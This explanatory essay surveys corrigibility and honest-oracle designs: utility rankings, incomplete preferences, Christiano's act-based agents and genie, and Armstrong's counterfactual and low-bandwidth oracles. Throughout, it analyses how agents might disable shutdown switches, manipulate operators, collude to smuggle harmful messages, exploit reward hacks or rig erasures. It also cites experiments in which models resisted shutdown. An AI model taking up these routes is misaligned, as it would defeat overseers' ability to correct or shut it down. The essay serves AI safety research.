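2. Access to the switch: a penalty for any change in the chance that the off switch works, compared with doing nothing.
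3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the agent says is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a penalty for changing how well the world serves a range of other goals, compared with doing nothing. One of these goals is that the agent's own values stay the same.
5. The ordinary task, with a utility between −B and B.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five, with the largest weight on the first and the smallest on the last. The task utility has a limit, so it can't outweigh the others if the gaps between the weights are large enough. Suppose the last three weights are 6, 5 and 1, and B is 1. A lie lowers the sum by 12, because truthfulness falls from +1 to −1. The agent could gain at most 5 from lower impact and 2 from the task, so it doesn't lie.

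Small penalties are harder to rank above the task. With the same weights, an impact penalty of 0.5 subtracts 2.5 from the agent's total utility, more than the task can ever add. But a penalty of 0.1 subtracts only 0.5, and the agent would accept that to do the task better. Nayebi suggests rounding small penalties up to a minimum size.

Truthfulness mainly supports the requirement that the agent should not cause its own shutdown, since a truthful agent can't use false stories to talk people into pressing the button. The rule still allows statements that are true but misleading, and Nayebi relies on the impact penalty to block these if they would lead to something irreversible. An agent that says nothing also scores +1, so the rule doesn't make the agent tell people what they need to know.

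Theorem 1 states that, in a single round, the best policy for this agent is to propose an action, wait, tell the truth, leave the switch alone, keep its impact as low as possible, and pursue the task within these limits. If the human shuts the agent down whenever that would be better, and a shutdown is not harmful in itself, the human does at least as well as the neutral level. This last result uses Carey and Everitt's conditions, except that Nayebi assumes the human is vigilant, while Carey and Everitt require the agent to ensure it. The design is also demanding for the human, who has to approve every action.

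Theorem 3 extends the guarantee to many rounds and to an agent that has learned its utilities imperfectly, but only under very restrictive conditions. Each safety margin, the amount by which one of the safety utilities outweighs what ranks below it, must exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ). Here γ is the discount factor, and M is the sum of the first four weights plus B times the fifth. The margin for low impact is smaller than the fourth weight, and M is more than four times that weight because the first three weights are larger. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, which means that γ is less than 1/9. The agent must value the next round less than a ninth as much as the current one.

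The theorem's upper bound on the probability of a failure also contains a factor that grows quickly with the number of rounds. Over ten rounds, with γ below 1/9, this factor exceeds 9⁹, or about 387 million, so the bound is useful only if the errors in the learned utilities are tiny.

Successors obey the button because Nayebi defines the action that creates a sub-agent as copying all five utilities into it. This meets the fourth requirement within the model, but Soares and colleagues were asking why an agent would choose to build such a successor if it could build another kind. Nayebi's partial answer is the impact penalty, which discourages the agent from changing its own values. A machine that the agent builds by other means, such as by using the construction machinery, need not inherit any of these utilities.

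Proposition 4 states that if someone hacks an agent and overwrites its utilities, no program can decide, for every altered agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Such a program could also solve the halting problem, which asks whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, so an auditor could certify an agent for that many steps.

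### Priorities that nothing can outweigh

Nayebi's ranking depends on finite weights and a limit on the task utility. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue for a stricter ranking, in which no amount of task success can make up for ignoring a shutdown instruction.

The three researchers start from an agent whose utility is the sum of two parts, one for the task and one for its response to the instruction. If the penalty for disobeying is 1,000, the agent will disobey for a task worth 1,001. A larger penalty only raises the value a task must have before the agent disobeys. This happens because ordinary utilities have the Archimedean property, which means that enough of one good always outweighs a given amount of another. The researchers would drop this property and use lexicographic utilities,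 which rank options the way a dictionary orders words. The agent first compares its options by how well they respect the instruction, and considers the task only to break ties.

The preference must also depend on what the human says, so that shutting down is better after "shut down" and carrying on is better after "don't shut down". Benavoli and colleagues admit that an agent would find this hard to learn from examples of people's choices. They suggest that an AI model might give the developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, strict priority over a user's requests. Current models don't reliably do this. In Schlatter and colleagues' shutdown experiments, most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow a shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

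A strict ranking causes trouble when the agent is uncertain. Suppose one plan gives a 99.9999% chance that a shutdown will work and also cures a disease, and another gives a 99.99991% chance and achieves nothing. An agent that ranks a successful shutdown above everything else and compares plans by these chances chooses the second. It could always find another way to make a shutdown slightly more certain, so it might never start its task. Soares and colleagues had warned of agents that use enormous resources to check that they can still shut down. Nayebi's finite weights and minimum penalties limit this problem, but designers must still choose the weights correctly.

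### Thornley's incomplete preferences

Benavoli and colleagues report that the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved two results that explain why ordinary preferences are such a problem. An agent that prefers its button unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause a press. An agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

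Thornley himself proposes giving the agent preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. The agent prefers winning 200 games in two weeks to winning 190 in two weeks, but it has no preference between any one-week trajectory and any two-week trajectory.

Having no preference between two options is different from being indifferent between them. An agent that was indifferent between 100 games in one week and 200 games in two weeks would have to prefer 101 games in one week to 200 in two, which would give it a reason to get itself shut down early. An agent with no preference between the first two options can also have no preference between the second two. Its preferences are incomplete, meaning that there are options it neither ranks nor considers equally good.

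The chess robot example shows why such an agent wouldn't give anything up to avoid a shutdown. The robot can leave its switch alone, give up 10 games to disable it, or spend part of the first week practising.

| | Shut down after one week | Shut down after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 100 | 200 |
| Disables the switch | 90 | 190 |
| Practises first | 80 | 300 |

Suppose that disabling the switch raises the chance of a second week from 0.5 to 0.9. An ordinary maximiser disables the switch, because it expects 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 190 = 180 games if it does and 150 if it doesn't. Thornley's agent compares its options one length at a time. Disabling the switch loses 10 games at either length, and the agent gives no weight to the better chance of a second week. If the agent never chooses an option that is worse at every length, it leaves the switch alone.

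This comparison by length is the "weak indifference" of the earlier impossibility proof. The agent escapes the circle in that proof by giving up "sane pure bets". It leaves many bets unranked instead of ranking them wrongly.

The weakness is that most useful choices are better at some lengths and worse at others. Practising loses 20 games if the robot has one week and gains 100 if it has two. The robot therefore has no preference about whether to practise, even if it is almost certain to get the second week. It might choose at random, and would then perform badly at anything that requires investment.

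Thornley has since set out conditions under which the agent maximises expected utility but ignores how likely each length is. If it gives both lengths equal weight, practising is worth (80 + 300)/2 = 190 and not practising 150, so it practises. It would also practise if the chance of a second week were one in a million, even though it would then almost certainly lose 20 games for nothing. Armstrong's indifferent agent makes the same kind of bad bet.

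Small probabilities also weaken the protection against resisting shutdown. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance of a third week, in which case disabling the switch would gain the robot one game. Disabling the switch is then no longer worse at every length, so an agent that rejects only options that are worse at every length might disable it. Weighting the lengths equally would prevent this, because losing 10 games at each of the other two lengths outweighs gaining one at the third. It would not prevent this if the gain were 21 games or more.

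The proposal also gives the agent no reason to build obedient successors. A stop command that leaves the agent with one fewer game at every length is a bad option by its own rule, just as disabling the switch is. The agent wouldn't give up a game to build a successor that resists shutdown either, so it would probably build one that ignores the button, as with Armstrong's filter.

### Christiano's alternative

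All of these designs start with an agent that has a goal and then correct for its incentive to keep running. Christiano (2017), in an essay also called *Corrigibility*, thinks this starting point is wrong. He would instead build what he calls an act-based agent, which acts on its overseer's current, short-term preferences. People generally want an AI to turn off when they press the button and not to lie to them, so an agent that serves these preferences will turn off when told to and will not lie. Christiano writes that this "doesn't require any special machinery" or finely balanced incentives.

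Omohundro treated a utility function that refers to itself as an unlikely exception to the rule that agents protect their goals. Christiano expects something similar to be the normal case, because overseers have preferences about whether the agent protects its goals. He also thinks the agent needs only a rough model of what people want. If it is considering an action because it would deceive the overseer, it shouldn't find it hard to predict that the overseer would object.

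He answers the problem of successors by arguing that corrigibility tends to reinforce itself. An agent with a slightly wrong picture of its overseer's preferences still knows that the overseer would like the picture to improve. It therefore builds successors that are at least as open to correction as it is. He compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam, because a small misstep does no harm. By contrast, an agent that accepts correction only because it shares people's long-term values becomes their opponent as soon as its values differ slightly from theirs.

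Carey and Everitt give an example of how this can happen in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where an agent infers what people want. The agent can let the operator state a preference accurately or manipulate the operator in a way that scrambles the answer. If it thinks it knows how the scrambling works, it manipulates the operator and decodes the reply. If it is wrong, the operator's expected utility is −2/3, compared with 2/3 if the agent had asked and obeyed. Christiano also considers cooperative inverse reinforcement learning fragile. An act-based agent should avoid manipulating the operator, but only if it correctly predicts that the overseer would object.

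That prediction is the weak point. Yudkowsky has warned that an AI might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then behave in extreme ways when it reconsiders the same principle once it is more intelligent. Christiano disagrees because he expects corrigibility to shape how the agent reasons, rather than be a rule it thinks about. However, he accepts that corrigibility learned from examples can fail in unfamiliar situations, in which case it can't protect against such failures. A compensatory term doesn't have to be learned, but the agent still has to estimate it.

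Christiano ranked Armstrong's "utility-function surgery" as plan C at best. He conceded that the existing proposals for plan A, an agent unsure of human values, didn't quite work. He thought plan B, the act-based agent, would probably be the most robust, and that people would use it even if they expected plan A to succeed.

Armstrong defended his method more fully in reply to another commenter on *Double Corrigibility*, who wanted an AI to treat a press of the button as evidence about its true goal. The commenter's AI would listen to people who were sane, well informed and uncoerced. Armstrong replied that these words are hard to define and that such an AI has to work out what people's instructions ought to be. Under his own method, people's actual instructions often count without the AI judging them. He agreed that an AI with no other flaws wouldn't need this, but thought it very useful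 if the design might still contain mistakes.

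## Getting an honest report from a boxed agent

People can't use a shutdown button well unless they know what is going on, and most of the agents described so far have no reason to tell them. People could instead ask a separate, boxed agent that only answers questions. That agent would still choose its answers for their effects, so designers need a reward that is highest when it gives the true answer.

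### Christiano's genie

Christiano tried to find such a reward for the worst agent he could think of. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), he imagines a genie that is cleverer than all human scientists together and wants to destroy civilisation. It lives in a bottle and can speak only through a filter that the bottle's owner controls. The owner can either destroy the genie or release it into another world, from which it can't affect this one. More than anything else, the genie wants to be released rather than destroyed.

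Suppose the owner wants a proof of a theorem. Showing the owner any valid proof would be dangerous, because the genie could choose one with a threat or a trick hidden in it. Christiano's filter therefore reports only whether the genie supplied a valid proof, and always after the same delay, so the genie can't use the timing to send a message. The owner releases the genie after a "yes" and destroys it after a "no". The genie can't get a false "yes", because the filter checks the proof, and if the genie causes a false "no" by withholding a proof, the owner destroys it.

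The owner then recovers the proof bit by bit, using a new genie for each question. Suppose the shortest proof the genies can find, written in binary, is 101, though a real one might run to millions of digits. The genies fail to find a proof of length 1 or 2, but succeed at length 3. The next genie can't find a three-digit proof that starts with 0, another finds one that starts with 10, and the last can't find 100, so the proof must be 101. No genie has chosen which proof the owner reads. Christiano estimates that a cleverer version of this search would need about 80 questions for a proof a trillion digits long.

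Readers objected that the genies could work together to withhold every proof except one containing a harmful message, which the owner would then read. Christiano first answered that a genie that withholds a proof dies for it, and nothing the later genies do can make up for this. But a genie might commit to cooperating before it knows which question it will face, and expect the others to reason the same way. Christiano later added a note to *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

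Even if the genies couldn't cooperate, the scheme would suit only questions whose answers a program can check immediately. It couldn't produce forecasts, which nobody can check until later.

### Yes or no, at a price

In 2015, Armstrong proposed a way to ask a boxed agent about the future. The agent has a utility function v, and the designers want to know how much difference an event X makes to v. The agent can output a single bit, Y, which means "yes" or "no". A random process, Z, very occasionally takes the value 1 and erases the answer before anyone reads it.

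The designers replace v with a substituted utility, v#, which uses indifference in two ways. It makes the agent indifferent to all worlds where Z = 0, so the agent acts as if nobody will read its answer. It also makes the agent indifferent to all worlds where its answer doesn't match X, so the agent acts as if "yes" makes X happen and "no" prevents it. Finally, v# includes a charge, c, for answering "yes". The agent therefore expects E(v | X) − c from "yes" and E(v | no X) from "no", and answers "yes" if and only if

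E(v | X) − E(v | no X) > c.

Suppose v is a company's profit, which will be 10 if a new port opens and 5 if it doesn't. The agent can work this out but the designers can't. If they set the charge at 3, "yes" is worth 10 − 3 = 7 and "no" is worth 5, so the agent answers "yes". If they set it at 6, "yes" is worth only 4, so the agent answers "no". The designers now know that the port would add between 3 and 6 to the profit. With a charge of 4.5 they get another "yes", and with 5.25 another "no". Each answer halves the range, so they can get as close to the true value of 5 as they like.

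Since erasures are rare, people nearly always see the answer, although the agent chose it as if they never would. Armstrong liked that this gets the truth out of an agent without anyone having to define truth. The designers need to be careful about what they ask, because the difference between worlds with and without X need not be an effect of X. If the port is more likely to open when trade is already booming, part of the 5 comes from the boom.

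Armstrong also noted that indifference is tricky to define for an event the agent partly controls, and the agent partly controls whether its answer matches X. Suppose the designers simply give the agent nothing when its answer doesn't match X, and the port has a one in ten chance of opening. Considering only the erased cases, with a charge of 3, "yes" is worth 0.1 × 10 − 3 = −2 and "no" is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The agent wrongly answers "no" because it is mostly trying to predict whether the port will open.

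A compensatory term would fix this by making a mismatched "yes" worth 10 and a mismatched "no" worth 5, the same as when the answer matches. But 10 and 5 are the agent's own expectations, which the designers were trying to discover. A v# with this term is a pseudo-utility, and an agent might tamper with its expectation estimator to increase v#.

### Paying for a number

Armstrong's next design, in *True answers from AI*, needs no compensatory term. The agent reports a number, x, as its estimate of some utility u that lies between 0 and 1. Its entire reward is

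I_Z(2xu − x²),

where I_Z is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. The reward depends only on what the agent wrote, how u turned out and whether there was an erasure, so the agent can't raise it by changing its own estimates.

To see why honesty pays, let q be the chance of an erasure and m the agent's true estimate of u in the worlds where one happens, so that m = E(u | Z = 1). As long as x affects neither the chance of an erasure nor the value of u after one, the expected reward is

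q(2xm − x²) = q[m² − (x − m)²].

The agent can't change q or m, so it does best by reporting x = m, which makes (x − m)² zero. Calculus confirms this, since the derivative of 2xm − x² is 2m − 2x, which is zero at x = m, and the second derivative is −2, so x = m is a maximum.

If the agent's true estimate is 0.7, reporting 0.7 earns an expected 2 × 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.49 = 0.49 per erasure. Reporting 0.9 earns 2 × 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.81 = 0.45, and reporting 0.5 also earns 0.45. If only one message in a hundred is erased, the expected reward falls to 0.0049 for reporting the true estimate and 0.0045 for either of the other reports, but a maximiser still reports the true estimate because its expected reward is higher.

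Many rewards that look just as reasonable don't have this property. Suppose u is 1 if a company survives the year and 0 if it fails, and the chance of survival is 0.7. If the agent's penalty is the distance between x and u, reporting 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while reporting 1 gives an average of only 0.3. The agent would therefore report that the company is certain to survive.

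A payment whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports its true expectation is called a proper scoring rule. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a general recipe for making one. Take any smooth, strictly convex function g, meaning one whose graph always curves upwards, and pay

S(u, x) = g(x) + (u − x)g′(x).

If the agent's true estimate is m and it reports x, its expected score is g(x) + (m − x)g′(x), which is the height at m of the tangent to the graph of g at x. Because g curves upward, the tangent lies below the graph everywhere except at x. The expected score is therefore at most g(m), and it equals g(m) only if x = m. Choosing g(x) = x² gives 2xu − x², the quadratic score that Armstrong used.

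The more familiar squared-error penalty, −(x − u)², equals the quadratic score minus u². It is also a proper scoring rule, because x doesn't affect u². But the extra term matters if the agent has some other way to influence u. Suppose it can either guarantee that the company fails or leave it with its 0.7 chance of survival. Under the squared-error penalty, certain failure gives a score of 0, because the agent can predict it perfectly, while the 0.7 chance gives an expected score of −0.21. The agent would therefore ruin the company to make its forecast more accurate. Under the quadratic score, certain failure also gives 0, but the 0.7 chance gives an expected 0.49. An agent in a sealed box shouldn't have such a choice, but Armstrong preferred a score that would still encourage it to raise u if it did.

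### Other questions with the same score

With small changes, the quadratic score also works for other kinds of questions. In the table, I_A is 1 if event A happens and 0 otherwise, and every reward counts only if there is an erasure.

| What the designers want to know | Reward after an erasure | What the agent reports |
|---|---|---|
| The expected value of u | 2xu − x² | x = E(u) |
| The probability of A | 2xI_A − x² | x = P(A) |
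| The expected value of u if A happens | I_A(2xu − x²) | x = E(u given A) |
| Which outcome is most likely, and its probability | 2xI_A − x², where the agent also chooses A | The likeliest A, and x = P(A) |

In the third case, the agent earns nothing unless A happens, so it forecasts u as if A were certain. In the last case, the best it can expect from naming an outcome with probability p is p². If the possible outcomes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, naming them is worth 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, so the agent names the likeliest. With the squared-error penalty, the same three choices would be worth −0.25, −0.21 and −0.16, so the agent would name the least likely outcome, because it could be more confident that this outcome won't happen.

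Designers would probably most like to ask which of several plans would turn out best, but an honest answer is harder to get here because the agent favours plans that are likely to be carried out as well as good. Naming a plan is worth P × m² to the agent, where P is the probability that the plan is carried out and m is the expected utility if it is. For example, naming a plan with P = 0.5 and m = 0.6 is worth 0.18, while naming a better but less likely plan with P = 0.1 and m = 0.9 is worth only 0.081.

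Armstrong's answer is to replace the square with a higher power, r, which corresponds to g(x) = xʳ in the recipe. The agent then expects P × mʳ, and a large enough r makes the quality of the plan count for more than its likelihood. In the example, r = 4 is just enough, because 0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.0656 is slightly more than 0.5 × 0.6⁴ = 0.0648. But the designers can't know in advance how large r has to be. Armstrong also acknowledges that very low probabilities cause problems, which is a drawback if there are many possible plans and each is unlikely.

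A reader of the post asked about self-fulfilling prophecies. The reader thought that if a trusted oracle published the chance of a nuclear war between Russia and the United States in the next six months, 0.001 and 0.8 might both be accurate, since people would react to whichever number they saw. Armstrong replied that the erasure term deals with this, because the agent forecasts what would happen if nobody read its message.

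### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke developed this idea into a fuller design called the counterfactual oracle. People ask it for the value of some quantity F, such as a share price in three months' time. Usually, the system gives the oracle a reward of zero and shuts it down as soon as it answers, before anyone reads the answer. Occasionally, an erasure sends the answer only to an automatic judge, which waits until the value of F is known and then rewards the oracle according to a proper scoring rule. The reward is I_Z × S(F, x), so the oracle's best answer is E(F | Z = 1).

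If the erasure works and nobody can fool the judge, even an oracle whose main goal is to escape has no reason to send a message that would get it released. If people read the message, the oracle has already finished with a reward of zero, so its release earns it nothing. If nobody reads the message, it scores badly as a forecast.

The oracle can answer at any length, and can answer several questions at once if the designers add up the scores. But the judge must be able to score each answer without help, which rules out vague questions. It also means people sometimes have to act on questions whose answers they never see. If they ask whether a medical treatment will work, they must be ready to test it after an erasure, or the judge will have nothing to compare the answer with.

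Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees a forecast, the first company makes a profit of 25, the second makes 24, and so on down to the last, which makes nothing. If people do see it, the company's profit becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast, as in the earlier example. The oracle was a neural network with a single hidden layer of 128 units. It received a company's name, forecast that company's profit, and learned only from episodes in which its forecast was erased.

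The oracle's error fell to zero on episodes where nobody read its forecast, but not on episodes where the forecast was published. More training could not have helped, because the oracle already correctly predicted what profits would be if nobody read the forecast, and publishing it makes every profit 30% higher, such as 7.8 instead of 6. If each company comes up equally often, the average squared error on published forecasts settles at about 19.

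The drawback of this design is that the answer "might not even mean anything real to us", as Armstrong admits in *Contest*, a post that offered 1,000 dollars for good questions to ask an oracle. In the company example, anyone who knew the two percentages could work out the real profit of 7.8 from the forecast of 6, but people seldom know so precisely how others will react to a forecast.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

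Designers could instead drop the erasure and reward the oracle for being right about the world people actually live in. A forecast is self-confirming if it comes true once people know about it. For the company that would have made 6, the only such forecast is 10.5, the solution of x = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6x. An oracle could arrive at this number without planning to. If it forecasts 6 and sees a profit of 7.8, it might forecast 7.8 next time and see 8.88, then forecast 8.88 and see about 9.53, and so on towards 10.5.

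Whether the oracle stops there depends on how the designers score it. The squared-error penalty is zero at 10.5 and negative everywhere else, so an oracle scored this way would stop at 10.5. With the quadratic score, however, a published forecast of x earns 2x(4.2 + 0.6x) − x² = 8.4x + 0.2x², which keeps growing with x, so the oracle would announce the highest number it could. If nobody read the forecast, the two scores would be equally good at drawing out the truth.

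In *Predicting perverse donors*, Armstrong shows that a self-confirming prediction may depend very little on the facts. A donor has written a charity a cheque for £1,000,000, but first asks the charity to predict the amount. The donor then tears up the cheque and gives £1 less than the charity predicted, so the only accurate prediction is zero. If the donor instead gives £1 more than predicted, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. Neither prediction depends on the amount of the original cheque.

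There may also be no accurate prediction. If the generous donor gives nothing to anyone who predicts more than £1,999,999, every prediction is wrong. A self-confirming forecast is sure to exist only under certain conditions, mainly that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome.

Armstrong accepts that real donors don't behave like this, and that self-confirming forecasts will usually be close to what would have happened anyway. He worries about forecasts that make people try something new. Suppose the owner of a company that makes £100,000 a year asks an AI for next year's profit, and it answers "zero". The owner may assume disaster is coming and close the company, making the forecast come true. If the answer is £10 million, the owner may cancel every project except the one wild gamble that could earn that much. In another example, the forecast is £192,116,518,914.20.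 If the digits are read as positions in the alphabet (19 for S, 21 for U, and so on), they spell SUPERINT, a hint that the owner should build a superintelligence, which could then make the forecast come true.

An AI could give such an answer without malice if it were good enough at finding self-confirming forecasts. A simple forecaster is unlikely to stumble on one, but Armstrong fears that it could learn to find them gradually. It might first notice that forecasts of zero profit tend to come true, then slowly get better at predicting how people respond.

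An oracle that aims for the highest score may not even choose a self-confirming forecast. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If it publishes a probability p, the real probability becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-confirming, because each makes one of the brackets zero. Suppose the AI's score is twice the probability it gave to what actually happened, minus the squares of the probabilities it gave to a run and to no run. Its expected score is then 0.82 if it forecasts 0.1 or 0.9, and 0.52 if it forecasts 0.6. If it announces that a run is certain, the real probability of a run becomes 0.946 and its expected score is 0.946 − 0.054 = 0.892. This is the highest expected score available,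 so the AI overstates the danger and very probably causes a run. If it had forecast 0.1, the bank would probably have survived.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no scoring rule avoids this problem completely. For every strictly proper rule (one under which only the truthful forecast scores best when forecasts don't affect outcomes), there are situations with exactly one self-confirming forecast where a different forecast scores higher. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world reacts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-confirming, except perhaps when it gives some outcome zero probability. If there are only two outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, designers can choose a rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to a self-confirming one as they like, but they can't do this with three or more outcomes. In simulations with the quadratic score,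 errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

The counterfactual oracle avoids all of these problems because it is rewarded only when nobody has read its forecast. It would give the charity a forecast of £1,000,000, whichever way the donor was perverse.

### Doing without a reward

Christiano asked Armstrong whether the design needed a utility function, or whether an ordinary program that predicts the next item in a sequence would do. Armstrong (2019) answers in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that such a program would do. The program's input is a history of past observations and predictions, in which a special symbol marks each erasure. To get a counterfactual forecast, people add the symbol to the end of the history, and the program predicts what usually follows an erasure.

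Armstrong suggests that people could also ask the program for a prediction without the symbol and compare the two. In the company example, the program might predict 10.5 without the symbol and 6 with it. The difference, 4.5, would be the part of the first forecast that depended on people believing it. However, people would have to be careful with the forecast made without the symbol, since that one might manipulate them.

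The counterfactual oracle looks a lot like ordinary machine learning, a connection Dai (2019) makes in the title of *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. A supervised learner adjusts itself to match correct answers that somebody supplies. The oracle does this while in use, on randomly chosen episodes during which people don't see its output. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains a similar procedure that Christiano had described. The system first handles a case, and only then does a random draw decide whether people will label it for training, so the system can't tell beforehand which cases will be used.

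Researchers have since tried to design a predictor with no goals, which they call the Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) defines honest answers as "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". They should depend only on the predictor's starting assumptions, the kinds of model it can represent and its data, not on the answers' possible consequences. Armstrong's designs let the boxed agent have any goal and make honesty the best way to achieve it. The Scientist AI has to be trained so that no such goal appears, which is a stronger requirement.

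Some of these researchers also suggest asking counterfactual questions, to stop the predictor from using its influence. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who asks such a question and reads the answer knows that the question's assumption is false. If the outcome depends on what people believe, the answer describes a different world from the actual one. He accepts that forecasts influence people, since that is why people consult an oracle, but he worries that there may be several self-confirming forecasts, so that the oracle has to choose between them. For example, if a start-up has a 10% chance of success when the oracle forecasts 10%, and a 90% chance when it forecasts 90%, the founder's chances depend on which forecast the oracle chooses.

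Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range instead of a number, following a rule that leaves it no choice. The range should include whatever happens if people act on any part of it, and contain nothing else. If several ranges qualify, the oracle reports the smallest. Under some assumptions about how people react, this smallest range runs from what would happen without a forecast to the self-confirming forecast reached by starting there and repeatedly correcting. For the company that would have made 6, the range is 6 to 10.5. If investors act on 6, the profit is 7.8, and if they act on 10.5, it is 10.5. Every forecast in between also leads to a profit within the range.

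This is more informative than a forecast of 6 for someone about to publish it, and it makes no claim about a world that doesn't exist. But it wouldn't make Armstrong and O'Rourke's scheming oracle safe. Heitzig assumes that some other program honestly predicts how people would react to each possible range. An oracle that wanted to escape could lie about those reactions, so it would need an incentive to predict them honestly, which is the problem the erasure was meant to solve.

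### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, has no erasures, so people always read the answer. The oracle's reward depends on how things turn out in the real world, and it may still want to escape. The design is safe because people let the oracle choose only from a list of answers and make sure that none of them could lead to its release. The list may contain just "yes" and "no", or every message shorter than the shortest one that people think could be dangerous.

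Armstrong later compared several kinds of oracle in a simulation. Each had to predict a number between −5 and 5, and lost the square of its error. The number depended on the prediction, and a prediction of 2.5 represented a hack of the system that reduced the error to zero. An oracle that could choose any of 101 values, a tenth apart, tried them all, found the hack and used it from then on. One that could choose only from the eleven whole numbers never found it. It settled on −2 or −3, about equally often, with an average loss of 1. A counterfactual oracle could give any answer, but its prediction had no effect during an erasure, so the hack didn't help it. It settled on 1, the correct average for the erased rounds.

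The whole-number oracle was safe only because 2.5 was not on its list. With a real oracle, people would have to judge which messages are harmless, and they might be wrong about a long list.

In return, they can ask about things that an automatic judge couldn't score. To find out which stock will do best next week, they can list the stocks and reward the oracle according to the rank of its choice, with 1 for the best, 0 for the worst and equal steps in between. To find out which research project to support, they can fund both the oracle's choice and another project drawn at random, and reward the oracle for how much better its choice did. People can make this comparison by any standard they like, even a subjective one. Armstrong and O'Rourke think a clever enough oracle would work out what people wanted without being told.

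Because people read the answers, self-fulfilling forecasts are a danger again. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle answers. Suppose three stocks would rise by 5%, 3% and 1% if the oracle said nothing. If naming a stock adds one percentage point to its rise, the first stock is still the best answer. If it adds five points, whichever stock the oracle names will rise the most, by 10%, 8% or 6%. All three answers then earn the full reward, and the oracle decides which stock does best.

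The oracle must also care only about the reward for its current answer. Otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over several answers that are each harmless on their own. Using several oracles may not help. Suppose people think that messages of up to 5 bits are safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If they can't tell whether the first half is right until they have the second, each oracle can supply half of a message that gets both of them released. Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that people should split a question only if they can check and reward each part before asking for the next.

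Christiano's search for a proof breaks this rule. His filter can check only a "yes", because the genie then has to hand over a proof. A genie that says it found no proof beginning with 0 may be hiding one, and enough such false answers could determine every digit of what the owner finally reads.

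## The two constructions compared

Utility indifference and the honest-report design both make an agent plan as if only one branch of the future counted. For an indifferent agent, that is the branch in which nobody shuts it down or changes its goal, and for a boxed agent with an honest-report design, it is the branch in which an erasure hides its answer.

Utility indifference shifts the values in the other branch up or down until their average matches that of the branch that counts. The outcomes keep their order, so the agent still has a goal to pursue after a press. The honest-report design instead multiplies the utility by I_Z, which makes every outcome worth zero unless there is an erasure. That is acceptable for an oracle, because the designers want nothing more from it once it has answered, but it wouldn't work for a shutdown button. An agent that got zero after a press, whatever it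 did, would have no reason to shut down safely, and it would try to prevent the press if it expected more than zero without one.

| | Utility indifference | Honest-report design |
|---|---|---|
| Branch the agent plans for | Nobody changes its goal or shuts it down | An erasure hides its answer |
| Who controls the event | The operators | Nobody: it is a random draw |
| What the agent's estimator must supply | The expected utilities in the compensatory term | Nothing: the score uses only the report, the outcome and the draw |
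| What the agent does afterwards | Pursues its new goal or shuts down | Nothing: its episode ends |
| What successors inherit | No reason to obey the button | No reason to be safe when people read the report |
| What the operators get | A way to correct the agent | A forecast for a world where nobody reads it |

Most of these differences come from who controls the event. A shutdown button is useful only if people can press it when they choose, so an agent that can persuade or alarm people can change the chance of a press. The compensatory term cancels what the agent would gain by doing this, but the agent itself has to estimate the term. An erasure doesn't have to respond to anything, so designers can leave it to a random draw and omit the compensatory term.

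The operators must also follow the draw when deciding whether to erase an answer. If they switch off the erasures for urgent questions because they need the answers, an oracle that recognises an urgent question can predict that every answer will earn it zero, so it has no reason to tell the truth. The same happens if the draw comes before the oracle answers and the oracle can find out the result. Armstrong's off switch has a similar weakness, since its signal must always have some chance of failing.

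### When the agent can influence the erasure

Armstrong preferred the honest-report design because it doesn't use pseudo-utilities, so an agent can't raise its score by rewiring its expectation estimator. But his proof that honesty is the agent's best strategy also assumes that the erasure is unriggable, meaning that the agent can't affect its probability. The figures below come from applying his formula to a case he leaves out, in which the agent can affect that probability.

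If the agent's true estimate of u is m and the chance of an erasure is q, an honest report earns q × m² on average. With m = 0.7 and q = 1%, this is 0.0049. If the agent can raise q to 2%, it doubles its expected reward to 0.0098 without changing its report. It therefore has a reason to cause erasures, just as a robot with too large a reward for shutting down has a reason to get its button pressed.

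A score that is negative on average has the opposite effect. Suppose u is 1 if a company survives and 0 if it fails, and designers use the squared-error penalty. The agent expects a score of −0.21 from each erasure, so it gains by making erasures rarer. If it can prevent all erasures, its score is zero whatever it writes, so it has no reason to be honest.

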